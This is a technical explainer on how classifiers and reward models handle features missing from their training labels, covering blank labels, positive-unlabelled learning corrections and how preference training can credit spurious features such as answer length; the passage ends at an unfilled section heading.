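# How learned reward models and classifiers treat features absent from their training labels

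## What a missing label can mean

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that people have labelled, and the labels nearly always leave out most of what the examples contain. For example, a photograph captioned "a man with a bicycle" may also show a dog. Similarly, a person comparing two chatbot answers to the same question may write only "the first is better" when the first is both longer and more accurate, so the label doesn't show which of these decided the judgment. A *feature* is any property of an example that a model could respond to, such as the dog or the length of the answer. An *unlabelled feature* is one that the training labels don't record, whether or not the example has it.

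A label can omit either the answer a program has to give or the reason for that answer. A program that lists the contents of photographs has to decide whether there is a dog, and the caption omits that answer. It is usually easy to recover, since anyone can look at the photograph again and see the dog. A program that scores chatbot answers has to produce an overall verdict, which the label supplies, but the label doesn't record whether length affected the verdict. That is harder to recover, because although both answers' lengths are visible, whether length counted is a fact about one person's judgement at the time, and that person may not know.

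### From labels to trained models

The photograph suits a *multi-label classifier*, a model that gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each of many classes. These probabilities need not add up to one, so the same picture can get 0.9 for "man", 0.8 for "bicycle" and 0.7 for "dog". Each training photograph comes with a list that has one entry per class. The training program runs the photograph through the model, compares each probability with the matching entry, and computes a penalty, called the loss, that grows with the difference between them. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, developers use the model on unlabelled photographs.

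A complete list marks every entry "present" or "absent", but captions do not yield complete lists. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) derives its labels by checking which of 1,000 common caption words occur in any of a photograph's five captions. A word that occurs is marked "present", but a word that does not occur gives less reliable information. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) uses a third symbol for such entries because the true value could be either. Such an entry is a *blank label*. The simplest ways to handle it in the loss are to count it as "absent" (*assume-negative training*) or to leave it out (*masking*).

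The two chatbot answers form a *preference pair*, which is two outputs with a label that records which is better, usually without a reason. Developers use large numbers of these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs as people would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small final layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a question and an answer into one number, the score. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer scores higher than the other. The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, so equal scores mean a fifty-fifty prediction, and adding ten points to both leaves the prediction the same.

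Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. In an example from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the better of two. However, a preference pair carries very little information. Lambert notes that some projects let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduce the mark to "better" or "worse" for training. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, only less wrong than the other one.

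Developers then use the scores to train another model, the *policy*. The policy writes answers to a collection of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, now one of several components in the later training of chatbots. The policy's answers are new, so no rater has compared them, and the reward model must score them with all their features, including those that no rater ever gave as a reason. If the score rises with length, training pushes the policy towards long answers whether or not any rater cared about length.

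### Why people leave things out

Most of what a caption omits is not in the picture, because any one photograph contains only a few of the thousands of things that a label list might cover. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that nobody captions a photograph of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". The paper traces such omissions to the conversational maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, under which a speaker gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more.

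However, people following the same maxims also leave out things in plain view. They omit some details because they are too obvious. In the examples of Misra and colleagues, a caption calls a Vespa yellow, but no caption calls bananas yellow, because bananas typically are. People omit other details because they seem unimportant. One caption mentions a bicycle, while another leaves out a bicycle that matters little to the scene. Similarly, an annotator may write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats" because counting takes more effort and few readers want the number. What is worth mentioning also depends on the question under discussion. As Kamath and colleagues point out, someone who has just adopted the cat in a photograph will write about the cat. A paid annotator who knows neither the occasion nor the readers can rely only on general habits.

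Annotators also often miss rare classes, according to Cole and colleagues, who add that small objects in high-resolution images are hard to find and that confirming something is absent can be harder than spotting that it is present. In medicine, the information may be missing before anyone writes a label. Bekker and Davis (2018) write in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a patient's record lists the diseases doctors have diagnosed and seldom those the patient does not have, so a record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to a healthy person or to a diabetic who never saw a doctor. Omissions are occasionally deliberate, as when smokers deny in surveys that they smoke.

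Finally, a label can be missing because nobody asked for it. The nature-photography dataset iNaturalist has many pictures of insects on plants in which only one of the two organisms is labeled. If the label is for the insect, an annotator can see the plant but has nowhere to record its name.

Raters comparing pairs of answers are typically asked only which they prefer, not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the qualities that raters weigh together, and their choice combines all of these into a single signal. Asking for reasons would still miss some influences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may choose a longer answer because it *appears* more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong one. The rater is unlikely to give length or a confident tone as the reason. Flattery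 is even harder to catch, because it often falls outside the criteria that developers think to give raters.

A missing "dog" label can mean that the image contains no dog, that the annotator didn't notice the dog, or that the annotator didn't think it worth mentioning. Bekker and Davis consider the simplest case, in which an example without a positive label is either truly negative, or positive and not selected for labelling. No method can separate the two without some assumption about how the labels came about or how the classes are distributed. Research on language learning has the same difficulty. A child who never hears "she explained him the story" might conclude that English forbids it, but perhaps the occasion seldom arose, or speakers prefer "explained the story to him". Zhao (2026) argues in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* that the weight of such an absence depends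 on how often the expression could have come up. Similarly, an empty box beside "dog" is close to a "no" if the annotator worked through a checklist item by item, while a caption that omits the word is much weaker evidence that there was no dog.

### Five treatments of an unlabelled feature

Whatever the reason a label is missing, the trained model will still output a number for the dog and a score for the long answer. It may treat the unlabelled feature as absent, irrelevant, unknown or a stand-in for what people did label, or it may score the feature using patterns learned in earlier training. A model can come to behave in any of these ways without its developers having chosen it.

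Early work on incomplete label lists commonly treated unmentioned things as absent, according to *Exploring Partial Multi-Label Learning via Integrating Semantic Co-occurrence Knowledge* (2025). This is reasonable because many blanks are real absences, but the model learns the omissions too. Misra and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as a mimic of its annotators, which estimates whether a person would *mention* a dog in a photograph. It would give a high probability to a dog in the foreground and a low one to a dog half hidden at the edge. Treating blanks as absences has hardly any counterpart in a reward model, because a preference label has no entry to leave blank for a feature such as length.

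The idea that a missing label means a feature is irrelevant comes from research on how people teach. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask a person who has chosen between two mushrooms to name the features that mattered, and infer that the others did not. If the person mentions colour and shape but not weight, the choice should still hold when the two mushrooms swap weights, so the researchers add the altered pair to the training data with the same preference. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) compare a "literal" learner, which uses only the explicit sentiment in a teacher's remark, with a "pragmatic" one that has further assumptions built in, for which they cite Grice. Inferring that an unmentioned feature did not matter is reasonable only if people had the chance to mention it, so a rater's failure to mention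 length is not evidence that length was irrelevant if the rater could only click on an answer.

A more cautious system would treat the feature as unknown. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. As written, her reward assigns lava an arbitrary value. But a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free training ground, so the robot should treat both as equally likely. It can then steer around the lava or ask for help. This requires a system that represents its own uncertainty. An ordinary classifier or reward model returns one number, and a middling number does not show whether the evidence is balanced or missing.

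A model can treat an unlabelled feature as a stand-in for the label when the two occur together throughout training. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Suppose every training comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and a reward model that scores boxes only by colour makes no training errors. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may favour the small red one. Colour is a *spurious feature* here because it accompanies the label in the training data without being a reason for it. More varied pairs would help, since a single comparison in which a large blue box wins rules out colour as the whole explanation.

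Lastly, the labels may contain so little evidence about a feature that training leaves a bias from pretraining in place. Reward models begin as language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that they inherit representations that shape their scores. Such a bias may have nothing to do with the rater or the preference pair.

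Applied to the photograph and the chatbot answers, the treatments lead to different behaviour on new inputs:

| Treatment | Classifier, given a new photograph with a dog | Reward model, given a new pair of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low probability for "dog", especially where people seldom mention dogs | Hardly applies |
| Irrelevant | The dog makes no difference to the probability for "bicycle" | Two answers that differ only in length score the same |
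| Unknown | The system signals doubt about "dog" or refers the picture to a person | The system signals doubt where length could decide the verdict |
| Stand-in | The dog raises the probability for "bicycle" with no bicycle in view | The longer answer scores higher even where it is worse |
| Inherited | The probability for "dog" follows what the network learned from earlier pictures | The leaning towards long or short answers follows the starting model |

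A single observation seldom shows how a model is treating an unlabelled feature. A reward model that favours long answers may be using length as a proxy for accuracy, may have inherited the preference from its starting model, or may be correctly reflecting the raters' preference for more detail. Changing the training helps to separate these explanations. If developers add pairs in which the short answer is the accurate one and wins, a model using length as a proxy should rely on it less. If they keep the original pairs but change the starting model, an inherited preference should change too. Only the raters can say whether they wanted more detail, and they may not be able to say fully.

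## What the training objective does with an unlabelled feature

Developers choose a formula for the loss before training starts, and for a classifier that choice largely settles what happens to an unmentioned dog. The usual formula is binary cross-entropy. For each class the model outputs a probability f that the class is present, and the penalty is

- −log f when the label is "present"
- −log(1 − f) when the label is "absent"

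The loss for a photograph is the average penalty over all the classes. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if the label is "present" and 1.61 if it is "absent". At a probability of 0.99, the "absent" penalty rises to 4.61, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

### Penalties for a blank label

Cole and colleagues give several ways to extend this formula to blank labels. Assume-negative training applies the "absent" penalty to every blank, and masking applies it to none. A compromise they call "weak assume negative" multiplies the penalty for each blank by a weight γ between 0 and 1. They set γ to 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes, so that in a photograph with a single "present" label, that label counts as much as all the blanks together. On average, this has the same effect as picking one blank at random each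 time the photograph comes up in training and treating it as "absent".

To see where assume-negative training leads, take all the photographs that look alike to the model, and suppose that annotators mention a dog in a fraction q of them. The average penalty for "dog" is

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression with respect to f is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = q. The output with the lowest loss is therefore the probability that an annotator mentions a dog. If annotators never mention a dog that isn't there, this probability is a product:

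probability of mention = mention rate × probability of presence

The *mention rate* is the probability that annotators record a feature, given that it is present. It can be low even when annotators make no mistakes. Cole and colleagues simulate sparse labelling by keeping one randomly chosen "present" label per photograph, so in a picture of a dog, a sofa and a lamp, each object has a mention rate of one third. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly gives the dog a score of 0.33 even if it is plainly visible, and at the usual threshold of 0.5 it classifies the dog as absent. Training on more such photographs only brings the score closer to 0.33. If the dog is alone in the picture, its mention rate is one and its score is close to one.

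The shortfall can be much larger. *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical case based on MS-COCO, a photograph collection in which people appear in about 45,200 training images, or 55% of the total. In this case, only 1,000 of those images keep their "Person" label, and training counts the rest as "absent". The mention rate is then 2.2%, so a classifier that fits the labels would give a clearly visible person a probability of about 0.02. Most of the errors that training tries to correct would be mistakes in the labels.

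Low scores do less harm if developers only want to rank photographs. If annotators mention a third of dogs, regardless of the photograph, every "dog" score shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. But when mention rates differ between labels, they can reverse the order of labels within a photograph. Suppose a portrait taken by the sea has a 0.9 probability of showing lips and a 0.4 probability of showing a boat on the horizon, and annotators mention 20% of lips and 80% of boats. The classifier scores lips at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the boat at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it ranks the boat higher even though the lips are more likely to be present.

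Real collections can be at least this uneven. In OpenImages, which has nine million training images, Ben-Baruch and colleagues found "Lip" labelled in 1,121 images and "Human face" in 327,899. The label "Black" appears in 1,688 images, while "Boat" and "Snow" each appear in more than 100,000. The number of labels for a class is therefore a poor measure of how common the class is. Ranking photographs by a single class is safer than ranking classes within a photograph, because annotators may mention any given class at a roughly steady rate when it is present. Even that ranking fails if annotators mention large dogs and skip small ones.

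Giving blanks less weight raises the scores without repairing the order. With weight γ, the output that minimises the loss is q / (q + γ(1 − q)), which always rises with q. In a system with 20 classes, the lips in the seaside portrait would go from 0.18 to 0.81 and the boat from 0.32 to 0.90. Both now pass the threshold, but the boat still comes first. Down-weighting also inflates the scores of unlikely objects, as the following figures for a mention rate of one third show:

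| Treatment of blanks | Output with the lowest loss | Object certainly present | Object present with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-negative | q | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Down-weighted negatives, 20 classes | q / (q + γ(1 − q)) | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Masking, with only "present" labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking assumes nothing about what the annotators left out, but if the labels include no confirmed absences, every remaining penalty has the form −log f, and a model can bring them all to zero by predicting "present" for everything. Cole and colleagues therefore rule it out for data with only positive labels. One of their alternatives uses a number from outside the labels, the expected count of classes per image, and penalises the model when its probabilities over a batch of images add up to too many or too few. This prevents the model from predicting "present" for everything, but it constrains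 only the total, not which classes are predicted.

Masking works better when annotators also record absences, but it can still give biased results. Suppose half of a set of similar-looking photographs contain a dog, and annotators record 60% of the presences and 10% of the absences. Among the recorded labels, "present" outnumbers "absent" by six to one, so the best-fitting output is 0.86 instead of 0.5. The output equals the true probability only if annotators record presences and absences at the same rate. Masking also discards a lot of data. In OpenImages, according to Ben-Baruch and colleagues, only about 0.9% of the training images have a label for "Cat", whether present or absent.

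Their own method combines the two treatments by masking some blanks and counting the rest as "absent". It masks the blanks to which the model currently gives the highest probabilities, along with blanks for classes that seem to be common. Because the raw labels are a misleading guide to which classes are common, they first train a temporary model with masking and count its predictions. The method can correct many false absences, but it depends on the model already being partly able to identify the objects the annotators missed.

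### Recovering presence from mention

*Positive-unlabelled learning* tries to undo the effect of the mention rate. It treats one class at a time and starts from some confirmed positives and a remainder that mixes positives and negatives. Most methods assume that the confirmed positives are a random sample of all positives, which means that every positive has the same mention rate, c. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that under this assumption

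probability of presence = probability of mention / c

A developer can therefore train an ordinary assume-negative classifier and either divide its outputs by c or lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c. If the mention rate c is one third, the threshold becomes about 0.17, and the plainly visible dog's score of 0.33 is above it.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's outputs over confirmed positives that it did not see in training. If these examples are unmistakable, their probability of presence is one and their average output is c. In an artificial test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled 20% of the positives and obtained an estimate of 0.193 from 20 held-out examples. But if the confirmed positives are ambiguous, with an average probability of presence of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8c and the corrected probabilities are 25% too high. The outputs must also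 be accurate probabilities before the correction is applied. Logistic regression usually provides these, but the outputs of some other methods need adjusting first.

The labels alone do not determine c. If annotators mention a dog in 10% of photographs, 10% may contain dogs that annotators always mention, or 30% may contain dogs that annotators mention a third of the time. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lists the extra assumptions that researchers have used to choose between such explanations. All of them attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low mention rate and as few as possible to the class being rare. The weakest requires only that the negatives not be a mixture that contains the positives.

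Elkan and Noto also show how to build the correction into the training data by entering each unlabelled example twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, with weights that add up to one. For example, suppose a photograph has a 0.75 probability of containing a dog, and annotators mention one dog in three. If nobody mentions a dog in the photograph, that is weak evidence against one and lowers the probability to 0.67. The photograph therefore enters training as two thirds of a positive and one third of a negative, whereas assume-negative training would enter it as a whole negative.

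Later methods build the correction into the loss itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PUe*, give the derivation for a large unlabelled pile that is a fair sample of all photographs. Suppose 30% of the pile contains dogs. The average "absent" penalty over the pile then mixes two things: a deserved penalty on the photographs without dogs and an undeserved one on the photographs with them. The confirmed dog photographs show how large the undeserved part is, because a program can compute the penalty they would incur if their labels were "absent". Subtracting this part gives

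estimated loss = 0.3 × average "present" penalty on confirmed dogs + average "absent" penalty on the pile − 0.3 × average "absent" penalty on confirmed dogs

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the loss complete labels would give. This holds only if the assumed share of dogs (here 30%) is correct and the confirmed dogs are typical of all dogs.

Because of the minus sign in the formula, a flexible network can push the estimated loss below zero, which is impossible for a real loss. It may memorise the confirmed dogs, giving each a probability of 0.999, and give every photograph in the pile a probability close to zero. The "absent" penalty on a confirmed dog is then 6.9, so the formula subtracts about 2.1 from terms that are almost zero. The network has learned to tell the confirmed photographs from the rest without learning anything about dogs. A common fix is to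 stop the estimated penalty on the dog-free photographs from falling below zero.

### When mention depends on the example

Annotators rarely mention all dogs at the same rate. Suppose half of all dogs are in the foreground, where annotators mention 80% of them, and half are in the background, where they mention 20%, though all are plainly dogs. An assume-negative classifier gives foreground dogs 0.8 and background dogs 0.2. Four fifths of the confirmed dogs are in the foreground, so Elkan and Noto's average over the confirmed dogs gives an estimated mention rate of 0.68, when the true overall rate is 0.5. Dividing by 0.68 gives foreground dogs a "probability" of 1.18, which is impossible, and background dogs one of 0.29, which still classifies them as absent.

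The unbiased loss has the same problem. It estimates the undeserved penalty on all dogs from the confirmed dogs, which are now mostly in the foreground. More data doesn't shrink the error, because a larger sample from the same annotators has the same imbalance.

Bekker and colleagues replace the constant c with a separate mention rate for each example, e(x), which they call the propensity score. A confirmed background dog with a mention rate of 0.2 stands for five dogs, of which annotators missed four, so it enters the loss as five positives and *minus* four negatives. The minus four cancels the four missed dogs, which enter the loss elsewhere as negatives. If the mention rates are right, this loss too is unbiased.

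If the estimated rates are wrong, the error for each positive is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true rate and ê is the estimate. Estimating twice the true rate gives a factor of 0.5, while estimating half of it gives −1, an error twice as large in the opposite direction. Underestimates are therefore more dangerous, and they lead the model to predict the class more often than it occurs. The rates for photographs without dogs do not matter.

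Developers cannot estimate a separate mention rate for every photograph without further restrictions, because a missing label could always mean either a low mention rate or no dog. Bekker and colleagues assume that the mention rate depends on fewer attributes than the presence of the class does. If it depends only on where the dog stands, a developer can split the photographs into foreground and background groups and treat the rate as constant within each. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes, so they also propose a procedure that alternates between fitting a classifier and fitting the mention rates. Developers may be able to choose a plausible restriction when they know what annotators could see or were asked to do, but for captions from the web they usually have to guess.

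*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that modelling uneven mention can also reduce accuracy when the mention rate is constant, because the method uses data to estimate differences that do not exist. *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) offers a statistical test that distinguishes constant mention rates from those that vary with an example's attributes, even when the class's frequency is unknown. The paper reports that the test worked reliably on synthetic and real data and made later training more robust.

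### How the corrections compare

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested their correction for uneven mention on data with non-uniform labels. Adding it to the plain unbiased loss raised accuracy from 85.2% to 92.3% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 76.3% to 79.3% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On data from Alzheimer's patients and controls, where such a method would be most useful, the gain was smaller, from 63.5% to 65.3%, and within the variation between runs.

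Comparisons between methods have been hard to trust, partly because many researchers tuned them on validation data with confirmed negatives, which positive-unlabelled learning is supposed to do without. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods under common rules in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. Some early, simple methods did well, but no method was best on every task. For example, a version of Dist-PU, a 2022 method, had the highest accuracy on one CIFAR-10 task, at 87.1%, when the team chose settings without confirmed negatives. On a task built from ten easily distinguished categories of photographs, it reached only 72.0%, against 78.8% for the best method.

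The benchmark also revealed a mistake in how researchers had been testing the unbiased loss. The formula requires the unlabelled pile to be a fair sample of all photographs, but many experiments build the pile by removing the labelled examples. If 30% of photographs contain dogs and researchers label and remove a third of those, the share of dogs in the pile falls to 22%. With the pile built this way, accuracy fell as the number of labelled positives rose. Putting the labelled examples back into the pile when computing its penalty solves the problem. On the first CIFAR-10 task, this raised the accuracy of the plain unbiased loss from 80.2% to 85.9%, a gain as large as many of the differences between competing methods.

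The 17 methods included PUe, which corrects for uneven mention, although the benchmark's labels had constant mention rates and needed no such correction. PUe did worse than the plain unbiased loss on the first CIFAR-10 task (77.9% against 80.2%) and better on the second (68.6% against 66.2%), so the unnecessary correction did not consistently hurt performance. *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended such comparisons to 18 methods and 2,880 evaluations, varying both the mention rate and its unevenness, and found trade-offs between accuracy and computation.

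Newer work moves away from deriving a correction for each dataset. *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives* combines a corrected loss with pseudo-labelling, which fills in missing labels with a model's own predictions. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on many synthetic datasets with hidden labels. Given a new dataset, it predicts the missing labels in one pass without further training. It beat four standard methods in average accuracy on 20 tasks that the researchers created by hiding labels in real data.

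Liu and colleagues' method gives unknown labels their own code, whose meaning the model learns during training. Comparable models for fully labelled tables fill a missing label with the average of the known ones, but here every known label is positive, so the average would mark every blank as positive too. The method still assumes that confirmed positives are a random sample, and it would need other training data to handle annotators who skip dogs in the background.

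### Preference pairs and the credit for a choice

None of these corrections carries over directly to reward models, because preference labels have no blanks and so no mention rate to divide by. Reward model training depends instead on how features differ between the two answers in a pair.

The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. As Lambert explains, this model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is e^r, where r is the score, this becomes

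probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

The effect on individual features is easiest to see in a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. Let w be the list of weights and Δ the list of feature differences, preferred answer minus rejected answer. The gap is then w·Δ, the sum of each weight times its difference. The slope of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

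−(1 − σ(w·Δ)) Δ

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so each pair changes the weight of a feature by

learning rate × (1 − σ(w·Δ)) × difference in that feature

The middle factor measures how far the prediction fell short. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by 2 and 0.02 when it leads by 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in focus on hard examples. It also makes features compete, because once length alone predicts the raters' choices well, training adds little weight to correctness.

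If a feature never differs within a pair, its difference is always zero, so the preference loss never changes its weight. Suppose both answers in every pair are equally formal and the weight on formality starts at −1.5. It will still be −1.5 after training, even if some pairs are formal and others casual, because the loss depends only on differences *within* a pair. When the model later compares two answers that differ only by one unit of formality, it predicts an 18% chance that people prefer the more formal one, although no rater ever compared answers that differed in formality. A starting weight of zero would make the model ignore formality, and a separate penalty on large weights would pull the −1.5 towards zero, but neither zero nor −1.5 comes from the preferences. Audits described later examine how much such starting values matter in language reward models.

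Training does constrain the weight on a feature that varies but has nothing to do with the preference. If the formal answer wins half the time, with everything else equal, any nonzero weight causes mistakes that raise the loss, so training drives the weight towards zero. The model has then learned to ignore formality. A model trained on pairs that never differ in formality may ignore it too, but only if the weight happened to start at zero.

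When two features always differ together, training divides the weight between them. Suppose the preferred answer in every pair is one unit more correct and one unit longer. Each pair changes both weights by the same amount, so if both start at zero they remain equal. Training could stop with weights of 2 and 2, which give a gap of 4 between the two answers' scores. Weights of 4 for correctness and 0 for length, or 0 and 4, would give the same gap and the same loss. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, so the split depends on their starting values.

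The split of weight between correctness and length can decide which of two new answers the model ranks higher. If both weights are 2, an answer with a length of 3 and a correctness of 0 scores 6, while an answer with a length of 0 and a correctness of 2 scores 4. The model ranks the long, wrong answer higher and predicts an 88% probability that people would prefer it. If correctness has a weight of 4 and length has a weight of 0, the same two answers score 0 and 8.

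The units of measurement also affect the split, so a feature can get most of the credit simply because its numbers are large. Suppose the preferred answer is always one unit more correct and three units longer, and both weights start at zero. Each pair then changes the length weight three times as much as the correctness weight. The larger weight also multiplies a difference three times as large, so length accounts for nine tenths of every gap in score.

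A few exceptions reduce the error but may not remove it. Suppose the correct answer always wins but is the shorter one in 10% of pairs. At first, the weight on length grows 80% as fast as the weight on correctness. As training continues, the ordinary pairs become easy to predict and the exceptions have more influence. The weight on length settles near 1.1 while the weight on correctness keeps growing, so length matters relatively less. If developers stop training early, length keeps much of its undeserved influence.

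Testing on held-out pairs will not expose the problem if those pairs follow the same pattern as the training pairs. Tien, He and colleagues found this with a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). The preferences depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so that distance fell together with the *signed* difference in position, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. After training on more than 52,000 comparisons, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly. But it had learned the signed difference, and gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the patient's head than to feeding the patient.

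The linear model is also limited because it has only one weight per feature for all questions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if a large share of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, training may raise the weights of detail and politeness even for questions where they are irrelevant. A rater may want detail in a travel itinerary but a single word in reply to a yes-or-no question. To represent this, a linear model would need an extra feature for detail in itineraries and enough pairs from both kinds of question to set its weight.

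### Where the linear picture stops

A language reward model ends in a linear step. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write its score as w·h in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where h is the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes for a question and an answer. If developers froze the rest of the network, the argument about weights would hold exactly for the numbers in h, but those numbers need not correspond to features a person would name.

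Suppose one hidden number equals correctness plus half of formality. The two responses in each training pair are equally formal, so the number differs between them only when correctness does. Raters reward correctness, so training raises the number's weight from 0 to 2. Because formality is part of the same number, each unit of it now adds one point to the score, even though no preference supported this. In the linear model with separate features, formality would have kept its starting weight of zero.

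More generally, with h frozen, one training step on a pair changes the score of any other answer z by

learning rate × (1 − σ(gap)) × h(z)·(h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Training on a preference pair therefore changes the reward for other answers according to how much their representations overlap with the difference between the representations of the pair's two answers. Whether the reward for length, formality or a confident tone changes along with the reward for correctness depends on how the original language model represents these features. In ordinary training the representations also change, so the overlap changes from step to step, and the simple rules about fixed weights and shared credit hold only as tendencies.

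Classifiers also share layers across classes. Under masking, a class with only blank labels contributes no penalty, so training doesn't directly change that class's final weights. Its output can still change, because training on other classes alters the layers beneath it. Under assume-negative training, false absences for one class can distort the layers that every class uses. Cole and colleagues suggest that this is why assume-negative training fell further behind training with full labels when they trained the whole network than when they trained only its last layer.

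The way a model computes its score can also matter as much as the loss. Razin and colleagues compared the usual reward models with *implicit* ones, which have no separate scoring layer. An implicit model scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the trained language model than under the original. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same preferences and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The implicit models were less accurate on paraphrased or translated test answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers attribute the weakness to reliance on particular words. Raising an implicit model's score for one answer may leave the score of a differently worded answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it.

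## How much annotators leave out

Most corrections for missing labels need an estimate of the mention rate, which researchers cannot get from the labels alone. They can measure it by having people re-examine labeled examples more carefully. In these comparisons, the original annotators recorded some features almost every time and omitted others in most of the examples that had them.

### Objects missing from captions

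*A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives an early estimate of how much captions leave out. It used 500 Flickr photographs in which paid workers had outlined and named everything they could find. The average photograph had 8.04 main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them, or about one third. The estimate is rough because the survey matched captions to objects using the names the workers had given, so a caption with a different word for the same object would count as an omission.

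Misra and colleagues made a similar comparison for 73 kinds of object in MS-COCO, where each photograph has five captions and a separate set of outlines for common objects. Caption writers mentioned even the most often omitted kind about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

These rates are higher than Ferraro's partly because an object counted as mentioned if any of the five captions named it. If five people each independently had a one-in-three chance of mentioning an object, at least one would mention it 87% of the time. Real captioners tend to skip the same things, so extra captions raise the rate less than they would if people chose independently.

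Misra and colleagues then tried to separate what is visible from what people think worth mentioning. For each word, their classifier estimates the probability v that the thing is in the picture and the probability r that people would mention it if it is. The predicted probability of a mention is roughly v × r, plus a small term for words that people use when the thing is absent. Training compares only this combined prediction with the captions. A visible bicycle that no caption mentions can therefore have a v of 0.9 and an r of 0.1, because the predicted probability of a mention is then only about 0.09, which fits the missing label.

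A v of 0.1 and an r of 0.9 would fit it equally well. To deal with this ambiguity, the researchers first ran two rounds of assume-negative training, then let r vary for two more rounds.

Misra and colleagues tested the visibility estimate against the complete object labels, using a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks photographs with an object above those without it. The earlier method scored 63.7, the new estimate 66.8, and a model trained on the complete labels 76.3. The split therefore closed about a quarter of the gap. However, the model's prediction of what people would *mention* scored 66.5 on the same test, so the choice between the two outputs hardly mattered for these 73 kinds of object. The researchers attribute this to the low omission rate for large objects.

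A second experiment gives better evidence that whether annotators mention something visible depends on the photograph. When each word had a single mention rate for all photographs, the model predicted captions barely better than the earlier method (34.3 against 34.0, over 1,000 words). When the rate could vary with the photograph, the score rose to 36.3. Adding parameters without separating what is visible from what is mentioned brought no gain. The model had learned, for example, that people mention a hat on a cat but not the colour of a pumpkin.

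Kamath and colleagues found that the wording of annotators' instructions also affects how much of the usually omitted information they include in captions. A mention rate measured on one collection may therefore not apply to another, even if the photographs are similar.

### Blank labels in chest X-ray collections

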